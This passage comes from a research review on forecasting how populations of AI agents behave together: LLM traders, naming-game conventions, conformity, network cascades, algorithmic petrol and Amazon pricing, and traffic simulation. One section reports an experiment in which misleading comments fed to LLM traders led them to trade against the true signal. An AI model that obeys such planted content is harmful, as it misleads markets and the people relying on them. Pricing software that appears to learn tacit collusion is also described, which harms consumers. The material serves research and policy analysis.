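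Saxena and colleagues studied this adaptation by placing one agent, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash, among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produces bubbles. The two models had looked almost the same in tests with copies of themselves. In the mixed markets, both began by forecasting the fundamental value and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually and made bubbles form more slowly. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other agents' forecasts, earned more than they did, and made bubbles form and collapse faster.

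Gemini-3-Flash's output sometimes contained the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so its training data probably included descriptions of the 2008 experiment. This weakens the comparison. The researchers also tested only one market of six different models. Every market with five copies of Qwen3-14B had a bubble, whatever the sixth agent was, so although mixing models can make the outcome unpredictable, it doesn't always.

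### Pooling what traders know

Markets can also combine information that no single trader has. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private signals that together determined whether a security would pay 1 or 0. The traders took turns buying or selling and could infer each other's signals from price movements. For the securities in this experiment, theory predicts that the price reaches the true value in every Nash equilibrium.

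The prediction held only for simple problems. The price can be read as the market's probability that the security will pay. In the two easiest of the four versions, the median market's probability for the correct outcome was nearly 1. It was 0.73 in the third version and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The hardest version resembles a well-known puzzle in which people can see whether the others' faces are dirty but not whether their own is. To solve it, traders have to reason through more than two levels of what others have inferred from other traders' actions. Most human subjects fail at about the same depth.

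In April 2026, Galanis ran further markets with stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets reached the correct answer more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where markets that would have been confidently wrong with weaker models ended near 0.5. So an equilibrium forecast can be right for the same agents in one market and wrong in another, depending on how much they must reason about each other. Telling the traders to plan ahead, letting them exchange messages and giving them more rounds had no detectable effect on accuracy.

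### Equal accuracy, different risk

Groups can correct the mistakes of their members only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose two AI traders each misjudge an asset in 10 per cent of cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, which gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
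| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose two agents, tested separately, are each 90 per cent accurate. If the market can absorb one mistaken sale but not two, correlation between their mistakes raises the risk of failure from 1 to as much as 10 per cent. If a transaction fails whenever either agent makes a mistake, correlation lowers the risk from 19 to as little as 10 per cent. Separate tests would give the same results whether or not the mistakes were correlated, so to predict the risk, an analyst needs to know both the correlation and how the system depends on the two agents.

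Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, extend this to larger groups. If each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part disappears as the group grows, and the second stays however many agents join.

Copies of one model share the effects of its training, including gaps in the data and habits learned from human feedback. Models from different companies can have the same faults if they learned from similar text. Agents' errors may also be correlated because the agents read the same news or started with the same portfolio. For illustration, suppose 30 per cent of the variance in errors comes from the agents' model family, 20 per cent from information that all agents share, and the rest is individual. The correlation between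 two agents' errors is then 0.5 if they are from the same family and 0.2 if they are from different families. Mixing families reduces the correlation but can't remove the part that comes from shared information.

Evidence suggests that such correlations are common. Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and co-authors, who compared more than 350 language models and found about 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers. Shashwat Goel and co-authors reported the same year that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

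Ross and colleagues measured how correlated different models' trading decisions were. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and fundamental value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below about 0.010. Averaging an unlimited number of these models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

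The link with capability does not establish that better models make more of the same errors, because the scenarios also varied price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and sensible traders may respond to these similarly. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the link.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received an accurate signal of the asset's value, adding more of them made the price follow that value more closely. In a second experiment, every agent received eight comments per round, all saying that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that agents should trade on a lower estimate. The pricing error was five to seven times as large in a market of only language models as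 in one of only random traders.

Under the misleading comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This fits the claim that greater capability can worsen results, but three models are too few to establish it, and a model that follows instructions well may just have obeyed the comments. All three models traded in the right direction every time when the comments were neutral, so a test with only neutral comments would have missed the failure.

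## Predicting a population from measurements of one language model

Testing a model alone or with copies of itself covers only a few of the situations it will encounter in a mixed market. A more thorough composed prediction starts by measuring one agent's response to every situation that can arise in the group. Researchers have tried this on tasks simpler than pricing, mostly choices between two options, where measuring every response is feasible.

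### A bias that first choices do not reveal

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play the *naming game*. In each step, two random agents each choose a name from a short list of letters. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. An agent sees the results of its last five interactions. The prompt does not mention a group, so the agent has a reason to match its current partner but not to bring about agreement across the group.

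For all four models in the study, groups of agents nevertheless agreed on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In the simplest version, where the only names were Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with having no preference. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M more often than on Q.

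The cause lies in how agents respond to their memories. After one interaction, an agent almost always repeats a name that matched and drops one that didn't, so M and Q remain about equally common. After two interactions, the responses are less even. In this table, "M–Q" means that the agent chose M and its partner chose Q:

| Memory | Chance of choosing M next | Same memory with letters swapped | Chance of choosing Q next |
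|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | Q–M, then M–Q | 0.451 |
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.996 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, then M–Q | 0.841 |
| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 0.989 |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same probability in both columns. The eight memories are about equally likely at this stage, and averaging over them gives a probability of 0.563 for M. Almost four fifths of the excess over 0.5 comes from the first row, where the agent has failed to match twice. From then on, agents meet M more often in successful interactions, which strengthens the tendency to choose it. A test of first choices cannot detect this, because an agent with an empty memory cannot show how it reacts to failure.

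Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised the game from their training data. When they showed a model the prompt and asked about it, the model identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had worked. They also considered the agreement trivial, because agents in this game keep the last name that matched.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that repeating the first success would prevent general agreement, because different pairs succeed with different names. They also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was one opponent. Finally, they point to groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had all been using the weaker name and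 switched to the stronger one by themselves, whereas agents following the textbook advice would have kept a name that worked.

Both sides rely on models' answers about a prompt, which are weak evidence of why the models act as they do. The group bias is harder to attribute to leaked data, because it differs between models and the rules treat all names alike. For a forecaster, the dispute matters mainly when the situation changes. If training data influence the agents' choices, the measured probabilities already include that influence, but they may not hold in a game the models don't recognise.

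### From memories to group outcomes

A follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the response to every possible memory. With two words to choose from and up to five remembered interactions, an agent has 1,365 possible memories. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the two words instead of repeating each question many times. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and then simulated groups in which each agent chose words according to these probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with the groups of actual language models they were checked against.

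Interacting in a group could strengthen, create or reverse the preferences agents showed in their first choices. A single Llama agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". All four models had nearly the same first-choice preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

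The group's bias also grew with the number of agents, until the same word won every time. For one pair of words, this took two Llama agents, while for another, it took about 10,000 Qwen agents. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, so the average tendency determines which word wins.

Flint and colleagues explain this with *mean-field theory*, which describes a large group by equations in which each agent reacts to averages over the others. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

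dxₖ/dt = Σ xᵢ × xⱼ × Pₖ(i, j) − xₖ

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories. The sum counts the agents who arrive at memory k, and the last term counts those who leave it. Full agreement on either word is a resting point of these equations. To find out whether it is stable, an analyst adds a few agents with other memories and calculates whether their share shrinks or grows. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word was stable, or both agreements were. If both are stable, the winner depends on which of them the population drifts towards from its starting point.

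The equations also account for groups that never agree. For Llama and the words "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large simulated groups did remain divided. But the equations and simulations use the same table of probabilities, so their match confirms only that the equations describe large groups of agents that follow those probabilities. It is weaker evidence about thousands of live language models, which would have been too expensive to run.

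The product xᵢ × xⱼ in the equation is valid only if the memories of two agents who meet are unrelated. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same tables to simulate agents who keep meeting the same few partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, with 100,000 agents, "she" won every run against "he" when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed partners. This reversal grew stronger in larger populations, so it was not due to chance.

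Networks had a larger effect on speed. With four fixed partners, Qwen populations took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as fully mixed ones, depending on the words. With 16 partners, none took more than 1.8 times as long. A forecaster who ignores the network will therefore usually predict the winning word correctly but may be far off about how long agreement takes.

### Following the majority

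In the naming game, agents learn about the group only through their partners, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents complete information. In their main simulations, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others' opinions and states which opinion it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous opinion.

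Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The researchers measured the probability P(m) that an agent picks the first opinion. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the same curve fitted well:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion. If we count the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1, the average choice is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(β(m + h)). The population therefore stops drifting when

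m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided population, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of agents start with the second opinion, m = −0.9 and the average new choice is tanh(2 × (−0.8)) = −0.92. The majority grows slightly and settles at about 96 per cent, even though the agents are biased towards the first opinion. If h is 0.4 instead, the average new choice is tanh(2 × (−0.5)) = −0.76, so the majority shrinks and the population eventually switches to the first opinion.

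For any β above 1, a majority can persist against the bias if the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27, and for β of 1 or less no such majority can last. An analyst needs both parameters to apply this test. An agent with β = 0.5 and h = 0.4 also picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time in an evenly divided population, but its population always ends up with about 68 per cent in favour, wherever it starts.

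De Marzo and colleagues tested the calculated boundary on 20 random pairs of opinions for each model. For each pair, they ran ten simulations that started with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where this majority persisted from those where it collapsed. More than 60 per cent of all pairs were on the persistent side for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. In a population on that side, a temporary group of agents with a fixed opinion can switch the majority to the other opinion, and the new majority remains after the group leaves.

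The prompt contained only the other agents' opinions. Agents that also have arguments or evidence to weigh may conform less, so an analyst would have to measure their β again.

The parameter β can also depend on group size. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia found that language models follow a given majority less closely in larger groups. Itkin (2026), *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a single-author preprint, tested six models to find out why. All of them recognised a large majority in a list of any length, but some misread a narrow one when the list was long. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, its β no longer fell with group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both reasoning models, counted correctly without this help. If β falls below 1 as the group grows, the population can no longer agree, even though a test with 50 agents would have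 predicted that it could.

### Cascades on networks

Some agents in a social network have a few contacts and others have over a hundred, so any effect of the number of contacts on an agent's behavior matters even if the population's size never changes. Baumann and Starnini studied how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The posts were four short political statements, two about migration and one each about the police and gun rights. A few randomly chosen *seed* agents share a post at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shares it, the agent learns that m of its k contacts support the post and decides whether to share it too. Agents don't remember their earlier decisions and can't undo a share.

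The researchers measured f(m, k), the probability of sharing in one such decision, by sending the model the same prompt 200 times for each pair of m and k. An agent may decline at first and share later, so it needs a different formula to find the probability F(m, k) that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have. It has not shared only if it declined at every count from 1 to m. Because the decisions are independent, the probabilities of declining multiply:

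F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For the post "Migration must be limited", f(1, 3) was 0.20. Suppose, for illustration, that f(2, 3) is 0.6 and f(3, 3) is 0.95. Then an agent with three contacts has shared with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 once two of them have, and with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.984 once all three have. Repetition matters more for agents with many contacts. An agent with a 0.05 chance of sharing at each of ten exposures shares with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

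The function f then determines how far a post spreads. In a network where every agent has exactly three contacts, an agent that has just shared because of one contact exposes the other two. If f(1, 3) = 0.20, those two add 0.4 new sharers on average, so a cascade from a few seeds soon dies out. For the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", f(1, 3) was 0.82, which gives 1.64 new sharers, so the cascade grows until it has reached much of the network. The threshold between these outcomes is one new sharer per sharer, a result Duncan Watts published in 2002.

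With more seeds, agents increasingly see several contacts share, and the analyst needs an equation for the whole network. Let ρ be the share of seeds and q the probability that a given contact of an agent has shared without that agent's influence. In the network with three contacts each,

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × [2q(1 − q) × F(1, 3) + q² × F(2, 3)]

The contact is either a seed or has seen one or both of its other two contacts share. With 5 per cent seeds and the illustrative values for the migration post, q is 0.084. The same calculation for an agent with all three of its contacts gives a final share of about 10 per cent. Baumann and Starnini use the general version of this equation, in which agents have different numbers of contacts. The equation assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other, which was nearly true in their artificial networks but often isn't among people.

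The predictions closely matched simulations in which Mistral 7B made every decision, including the share of seeds at which a cascade suddenly spread to most of the network. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

### Why 2 of 10 differs from 20 of 100

When an agent saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, its probability of sharing was at most 0.01 for every post. When it saw 20 of 100 share, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so the model must also respond to the numbers themselves. The number of contacts who shared doesn't determine the response alone either, because an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts did so when between 12 and 18 had.

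The prompt gave both m and k, so misreading a long list can't be the reason. The model may treat 20 supporters as substantial support whatever the total, but the study did not test this. Better-connected agents also get more chances to say yes. An agent with 100 contacts has made up to 20 decisions by the time a fifth of its contacts have shared, compared with up to two for an agent with 10 contacts.

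Earlier studies had given every agent the same response. To measure the error this introduces, Baumann and Starnini treated each measured response as a function of the fraction m/k, averaged these functions over all values of k in the network, and repeated the forecast. On the most unequal networks, where most agents have three to five contacts and a few have over 100, the predicted final proportion of sharers was off by 0.17 to 0.38 on average, depending on the post. The forecast also put the proportion of seeds needed to set off a large cascade at 1 per cent or less, compared with 4 to 13 per cent using the measured responses.

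These errors are so large partly because the average gave each value of k equal weight, however many agents had it. Only 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but those values of k made up 94 per cent of the average, so the forecast treated ordinary agents almost like the best-connected ones. When the researchers weighted each k by the number of agents who had it, the error on the same networks was between 0.08 and 0.15. An analyst who weights k this way would make smaller errors than the first figures suggest, but they would still be too large to forecast whether a post will spread.

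No simple correction can fix the averaged forecast, because whether it is too high or too low depends on the post. On the sparsest network, averaging underestimated the spread of the gun post by up to half of the population. Agents with three contacts shared the post with probability 0.82 after one contact had shared it, but the average probability when a third of contacts had shared it was only 0.45. Measuring the response in one large group, as studies of fully mixed populations do, was usually less accurate than averaging. The researchers applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to everyone. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, every cascade spread from the smallest number of seeds, but when they matched by the number of contacts who had shared it, almost none spread.

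Averaging causes no error on a network where every agent has the same number of contacts. This may be why earlier predictions for fully mixed groups succeeded without distinguishing between agents.

The success of the full measurement is unsurprising, because agents without memory can respond only to the post, m and k, so the condition for exact composition holds. The failure of the averaged response is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy a forecast can lose when the measurement omits a single number in the prompt.

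Agents with memory need a larger table. In the naming game, remembering ten interactions instead of five would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Even without memory, measuring f took about two million queries per post. A single cascade on the most unequal network needs at most about 6,000, because an agent makes at most one decision per contact. To forecast one network with known seeds, running the actual agents a few dozen times would take fewer queries than measuring f. Measuring f saves queries when an analyst wants to compare many networks or starting conditions.

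### Cheap substitutes for language models

When agents see many numbers at once, nobody can measure their response to every combination. Itkin therefore replaces every agent with a *surrogate*, a model with only 2 to 12 parameters fitted to between a few hundred and a few thousand decisions. His main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to consume. The surrogate computes both decisions from the household's circumstances, the interest rate and a signal about the economy. Collecting 6,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model cost 67 cents.

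The simplest forecast describes the whole population by one average agent. If all agents see the same signal, the only error comes from chance in each agent's choice, and it falls as 1/√N in a population of N agents. For example, if each agent works with probability 0.5, the share who work typically differs from one half by 0.05 among 100 agents and by 0.005 among 10,000.

Adding agents stops reducing the error when agents see different signals and their response to the signal is not a straight line. Suppose an agent's probability of working equals the signal, up to a maximum of 1. If half the agents see 1.2 and half see 0.8, the first half all work and the others work with probability 0.8, so 90 per cent work on average. The average signal is 1, so a forecast based on it would be 100 per cent, which is 10 percentage points too high however many agents there are. With a straight-line response,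 the two deviations would cancel.

Let b be this lasting error and v the variance that the differing signals cause in one agent's response. The part of the error due to chance, √(v/N), shrinks to the size of b at

N* = v / b²

and adding agents beyond that number hardly improves the forecast. For the responses fitted to DeepSeek, N* was about 25,000 for consumption but only 29 for the decision to work, where the lasting error was 0.018. Itkin had specified five predictions for each decision in advance. All five held for consumption. Two failed for work, and Itkin identified the curvature as the cause only afterwards. The formula then gave an error of the right size without further fitting.

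The error also persists if many agents share the same mistaken signal, as the traders with correlated errors did in the previous section. If each of five communities has its own misleading news feed, the errors average out over only five feeds, however many members the communities have. A surrogate that models each community separately removes most of this error. Itkin repeated the test with responses fitted to 13 sets of decisions by models from five companies, and the predictions about shared and community-wide signals held for 12 of the sets. Because these populations consisted of surrogates, the tests confirm how errors average out, but not that each surrogate captures its language model.

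A forecaster can also match the original simulation without learning anything about how its agents behave. EconAgent reproduces *Okun's law*, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. But households that toss a coin to decide whether to work produce an even stronger correlation, −0.998, because output in this economy depends almost entirely on the number of people working.

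The *Phillips curve*, the tendency of wages to rise faster when unemployment is low, is a better test because nothing in the rules guarantees it. The published correlation was −0.62. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave −0.73 when the prompt asked for reasoning first and −0.43 when it didn't. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. Surrogates can reproduce the direction of the effect with little compute, but matching its size requires fitting them to the same model and prompt that the population will use.

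Itkin also applied the method to a harder case, TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with language-model traders. Surrogates fitted to the traders' decisions reproduced crashes and *fat tails* (more frequent extreme price changes than a normal distribution would produce) only when the *price impact* was right. Price impact is the amount by which a given surplus of buy or sell orders moves the price. It is a property of the market, so records of what traders decide at given prices don't include it.

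The same fitted traders can produce a calm market or a crash, depending on how far their orders move the price. Suppose traders respond to a price change of r per cent with surplus orders of c × r, and each unit of surplus moves the price by d per cent. The next price change is then c × d × r. If c × d is 0.5, a fall of 4 per cent leads to further falls of 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent and soon fades. With the same c but a larger d, so that c × d is 1.1, each fall is larger than the last. In the asset market of the previous section, by contrast, the experimenters set the price formula themselves.

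### Predicting how well a team performs

In 2025, Yubin Kim and co-authors published a statistical model that predicts how well a team of language models will do its job. They ran 180 combinations of tasks, language models and team structures, including single agents, agents working independently and teams with a coordinator, and fitted a regression to the results. On combinations left out of the fitting, the regression explained about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.51) and identified the best structure for 87 per cent of them.

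A single agent's score was one of the useful predictors. Once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding others brought little benefit or made the result worse. But the regression also uses measures that require running teams, such as the amount of duplicated work and the growth of errors as agents pass results to each other. It therefore extends the results of known teams to similar ones, rather than composing a prediction from tests of single agents.

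## Evidence from deployed systems

In the laboratory markets and simulated populations of the last two sections, researchers chose every agent's program and knew what information it received. Companies that use pricing software or automated cars rarely publish their systems' programs or inputs. Outsiders can usually record only what the systems do together, such as the prices at two neighbouring petrol stations. Field data therefore contain the joint behaviour that an analyst wants to predict, but seldom the models of individual agents from which to predict it.

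### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to study what happened when stations began to let software set their prices. Such software became widely available in 2017, according to trade publications. The records don't show which stations used it, and firms rarely disclose their pricing technology, as the same researchers note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), so they had to infer adoption from the prices.

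For each station, the researchers tracked four markers: how often the price changed in a day, how quickly the station reacted to competitors' price changes, and how strongly it responded to crude oil price shocks and to local weather (Clark and Ershov 2023). They used a statistical test to find the week in which each marker changed most sharply. Because one such break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this standard, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as the trade reports would suggest.

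The researchers studied each station's *margin*, the difference between the retail and the wholesale price. Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-managed station might be more likely both to buy software and to earn a high margin. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, which affects adoption and is assumed to affect a station's margin only through adoption. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, since head-office support makes the software cheaper for each station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

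The average hides a large difference between markets. Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft treats each postcode as a market and gives these changes in the mean margin:

| Stations in the market | Adopters | Change in mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | Not statistically significant |
| Two | One of the two | None |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents per litre (38%) |

In the published version, margins in markets with two or three stations also rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent, compared with markets where no station adopted.

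### What a trial at one station would have predicted

If a regulator had tested the software at stations without rivals before it spread, mean margins would have stayed about the same. The highest prices would have fallen, since the 2021 draft reports a drop in the 95th percentile of prices at these stations. A trial at one of two competing stations would also have been reassuring. Adding together the effects of each station adopting the software alone gives a forecast of no change, but the margin rose by more than a third when both adopted it.

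The probable reason is that software at a station without rivals never has to respond to a rival's price cut, so the station's records can't show how it would. Where both of two stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller that expects this response gains little from undercutting. A trial with one adopter does include price cuts by a rival, but only one side reacts at the speed of software. The automated station can still win customers by undercutting until the person who sets the other station's prices notices.

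Even a trial with two adopters could have failed if it was short, because in the 2021 draft margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the software gradually learned not to compete, and point out that the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues also needed a long time. But the stations' software must have learned differently, because a station that changes its price ten times a day sets only 3,650 prices in a year, while the simulated sellers were still experimenting two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds. Commercial programs can start from a better position because they first train on historical prices, sales and costs.

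### Doubts about the cause

The study's weakest point is that nobody confirmed which stations had the software. Some stations counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons, and some real adopters may have shown no clear break. Faster reaction to rivals is also one of the markers used to identify adopters, so the finding that adopters react faster is weak evidence about how the software works. But the marker doesn't explain why adopters became quicker to match price cuts but not price increases.

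The estimates also changed over time. Assad and colleagues estimated the effect of adoption by both stations at 28 per cent in their 2020 draft and 38 per cent a few months later. In their 2021 draft, they used three markers instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average effect on margins of 9 per cent. The effect had the same direction each time, so the finding that margins rise when all stations adopt is more reliable than any one figure.

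The instrument would be invalid if brands changed something else, such as their general pricing policy, when they promoted the software. As a check, the researchers instead used the quality of local broadband, which most such programs need because they run on remote servers, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates. Assigning stations to markets by postcode also introduces error. A station alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary, in which case the data understate the difference between stations with and without competition.

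Even if the software did cause the increase, how it did so remains uncertain. The researchers could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same program or different ones. Two copies of one program might share data through their supplier or try out new prices at the same time, which can be enough to raise prices in simulated markets. Programs from different suppliers might instead have learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

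### Fast and slow retailers online

A second set of field studies shows that sellers' prices can depend on each other without collusion or learning. Many online retailers run their pricing algorithms at regular intervals, such as daily or hourly, as Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied what happens when these intervals differ. An earlier version of the paper describes hourly prices from five major online retailers. Each retailer updated its prices at its own regular interval, and the faster ones appeared to use automated rules that responded to their rivals' prices.

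In their model, this difference can raise prices for everyone even if all firms behave competitively. The two-seller example from the first section shows why. Let seller 1 update its price every hour and seller 2 once a week. Whatever seller 2 charges, seller 1 soon moves to its best reply, which is 3 + p₂/4. If seller 2 takes this into account, it expects to sell

12 − 2p₂ + (3 + p₂/4) = 15 − 1.75p₂

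and its profit is greatest at a price of 4.29. Seller 1 then charges 4.07. Both prices are above the one-shot equilibrium price of 4, and both sellers earn more than the 32 they would earn there (33.2 for seller 1 and 32.1 for seller 2).

A test of seller 1's software would find nothing unusual, because the program makes the best reply to its rival's current price. An analyst who combined two such best-reply rules and ignored when each seller acts would forecast a price of 4 for both. The model of each agent has to include when it acts and what information it has about the other's rule.

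A fast seller that can commit to a rule could push prices up further. If seller 1's software always matches seller 2's price, seller 2 sells 12 − p₂ units and earns the most by charging 6, the monopoly price. Seller 1 would earn more in the short run by undercutting, so the higher price lasts only as long as seller 1 keeps the rule. Brookings also notes that firms' ability to commit to pricing rules in the short run can have important effects on competition.

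### Repricing cycles on Amazon

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies third-party sellers on Amazon, many of whom use *repricing tools* that adjust their prices automatically. Sellers that started using such a tool at first cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent, the opposite of the initial effect at German petrol stations. The tools' suppliers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get competitors to follow, and Musolff finds that competitors do follow.

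A small example with invented numbers shows how resetting can work. Two sellers of the same product take turns setting prices every 15 minutes, and each charges 10 cents less than the other but never less than $10. Without resets, both prices fall to $10 and stay there. If one seller's program raises its price to $15 every midnight, the other's follows to $14.90. The price then takes about twelve and a half hours to fall back to $10, and its average over the day is about $11.30.

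This result would be hard to predict from a test of the second program against a constant price, because the program would cut its price once and then do nothing. But anyone who knew both rules could combine them and simulate the whole cycle, since the programs react only to public prices and the clock. Prediction is difficult in this case because outsiders don't know the rules. Knowing only that sellers have adopted pricing software is not enough to forecast even whether prices will rise or fall.

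### Two cars at a junction

Road traffic provides a more direct test of composed predictions, because the records include much of what each driver could see. Waymo, which operates automated taxis, has published a set of such records made by the sensors on its cars. The edition that *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) used contains about 576,000 scenes of 9.1 seconds each. Most of the recorded drivers are human, so the data are evidence about how well models of individual road users combine, but only indirect evidence about how AI systems interact.

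How well they seem to combine depends on the scoring. Suppose cars A and B reach a junction together. Half of the time A goes and B waits, and otherwise B goes and A waits. After a few seconds, a car that went is 20 metres further along than it would have been had it waited. Two forecasters may each submit two versions of the scene:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate forecasts** | Both go | Both wait |
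| **Joint forecasts** | A goes, B waits | B goes, A waits |

As it turns out, A goes and B waits. *Marginal scoring* uses the best version for each car separately. Both forecasters have a version in which A goes and one in which B waits, so both have zero error. *Joint scoring* uses the single version that is best for the two cars together. The joint forecaster still has zero error, but each version of the separate forecasts is wrong by 20 metres for one car, an average error of 10 metres per car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, describes joint scoring and a simpler check, the rate at which simulated vehicles collide with each other.

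The separate forecaster's first version puts both cars in the middle of the junction at once, although each car's path is plausible on its own. Multiplying the marginal probabilities would give this version a probability of 0.25, but its true probability in this example is 0.

Some joint models solve the problem by producing complete scenes, each of which specifies a path for every vehicle. Others simulate the scene in short steps, with each vehicle's next move depending on what the others have just done. For example, suppose that each driver at the junction sets off with probability 0.1 in any tenth of a second, but stays put after seeing the other move. They clash only if both set off in the same tenth of a second. In each step, the probability that both set off is 0.01, and the probability that at least one does is 0.19. They therefore clash in 0.01/0.19, or about 5 per cent, of encounters,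 compared with 25 per cent if both chose once and independently. If the drivers are more hesitant and set off with probability 0.02 per step, they clash in about 1 per cent of encounters.

### Scores for simulated traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* tests models that simulate traffic in such steps, and defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. An entry receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. *UniMM* (2025) lists the measures used for scoring, which cover each road user's motion (such as speed and acceleration), interactions (including collisions and the distance to the nearest object) and position relative to the map. For each measure, the 32 simulations yield a distribution, and the entry scores well if the recorded value is probable under it. A weighted average of these results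 gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

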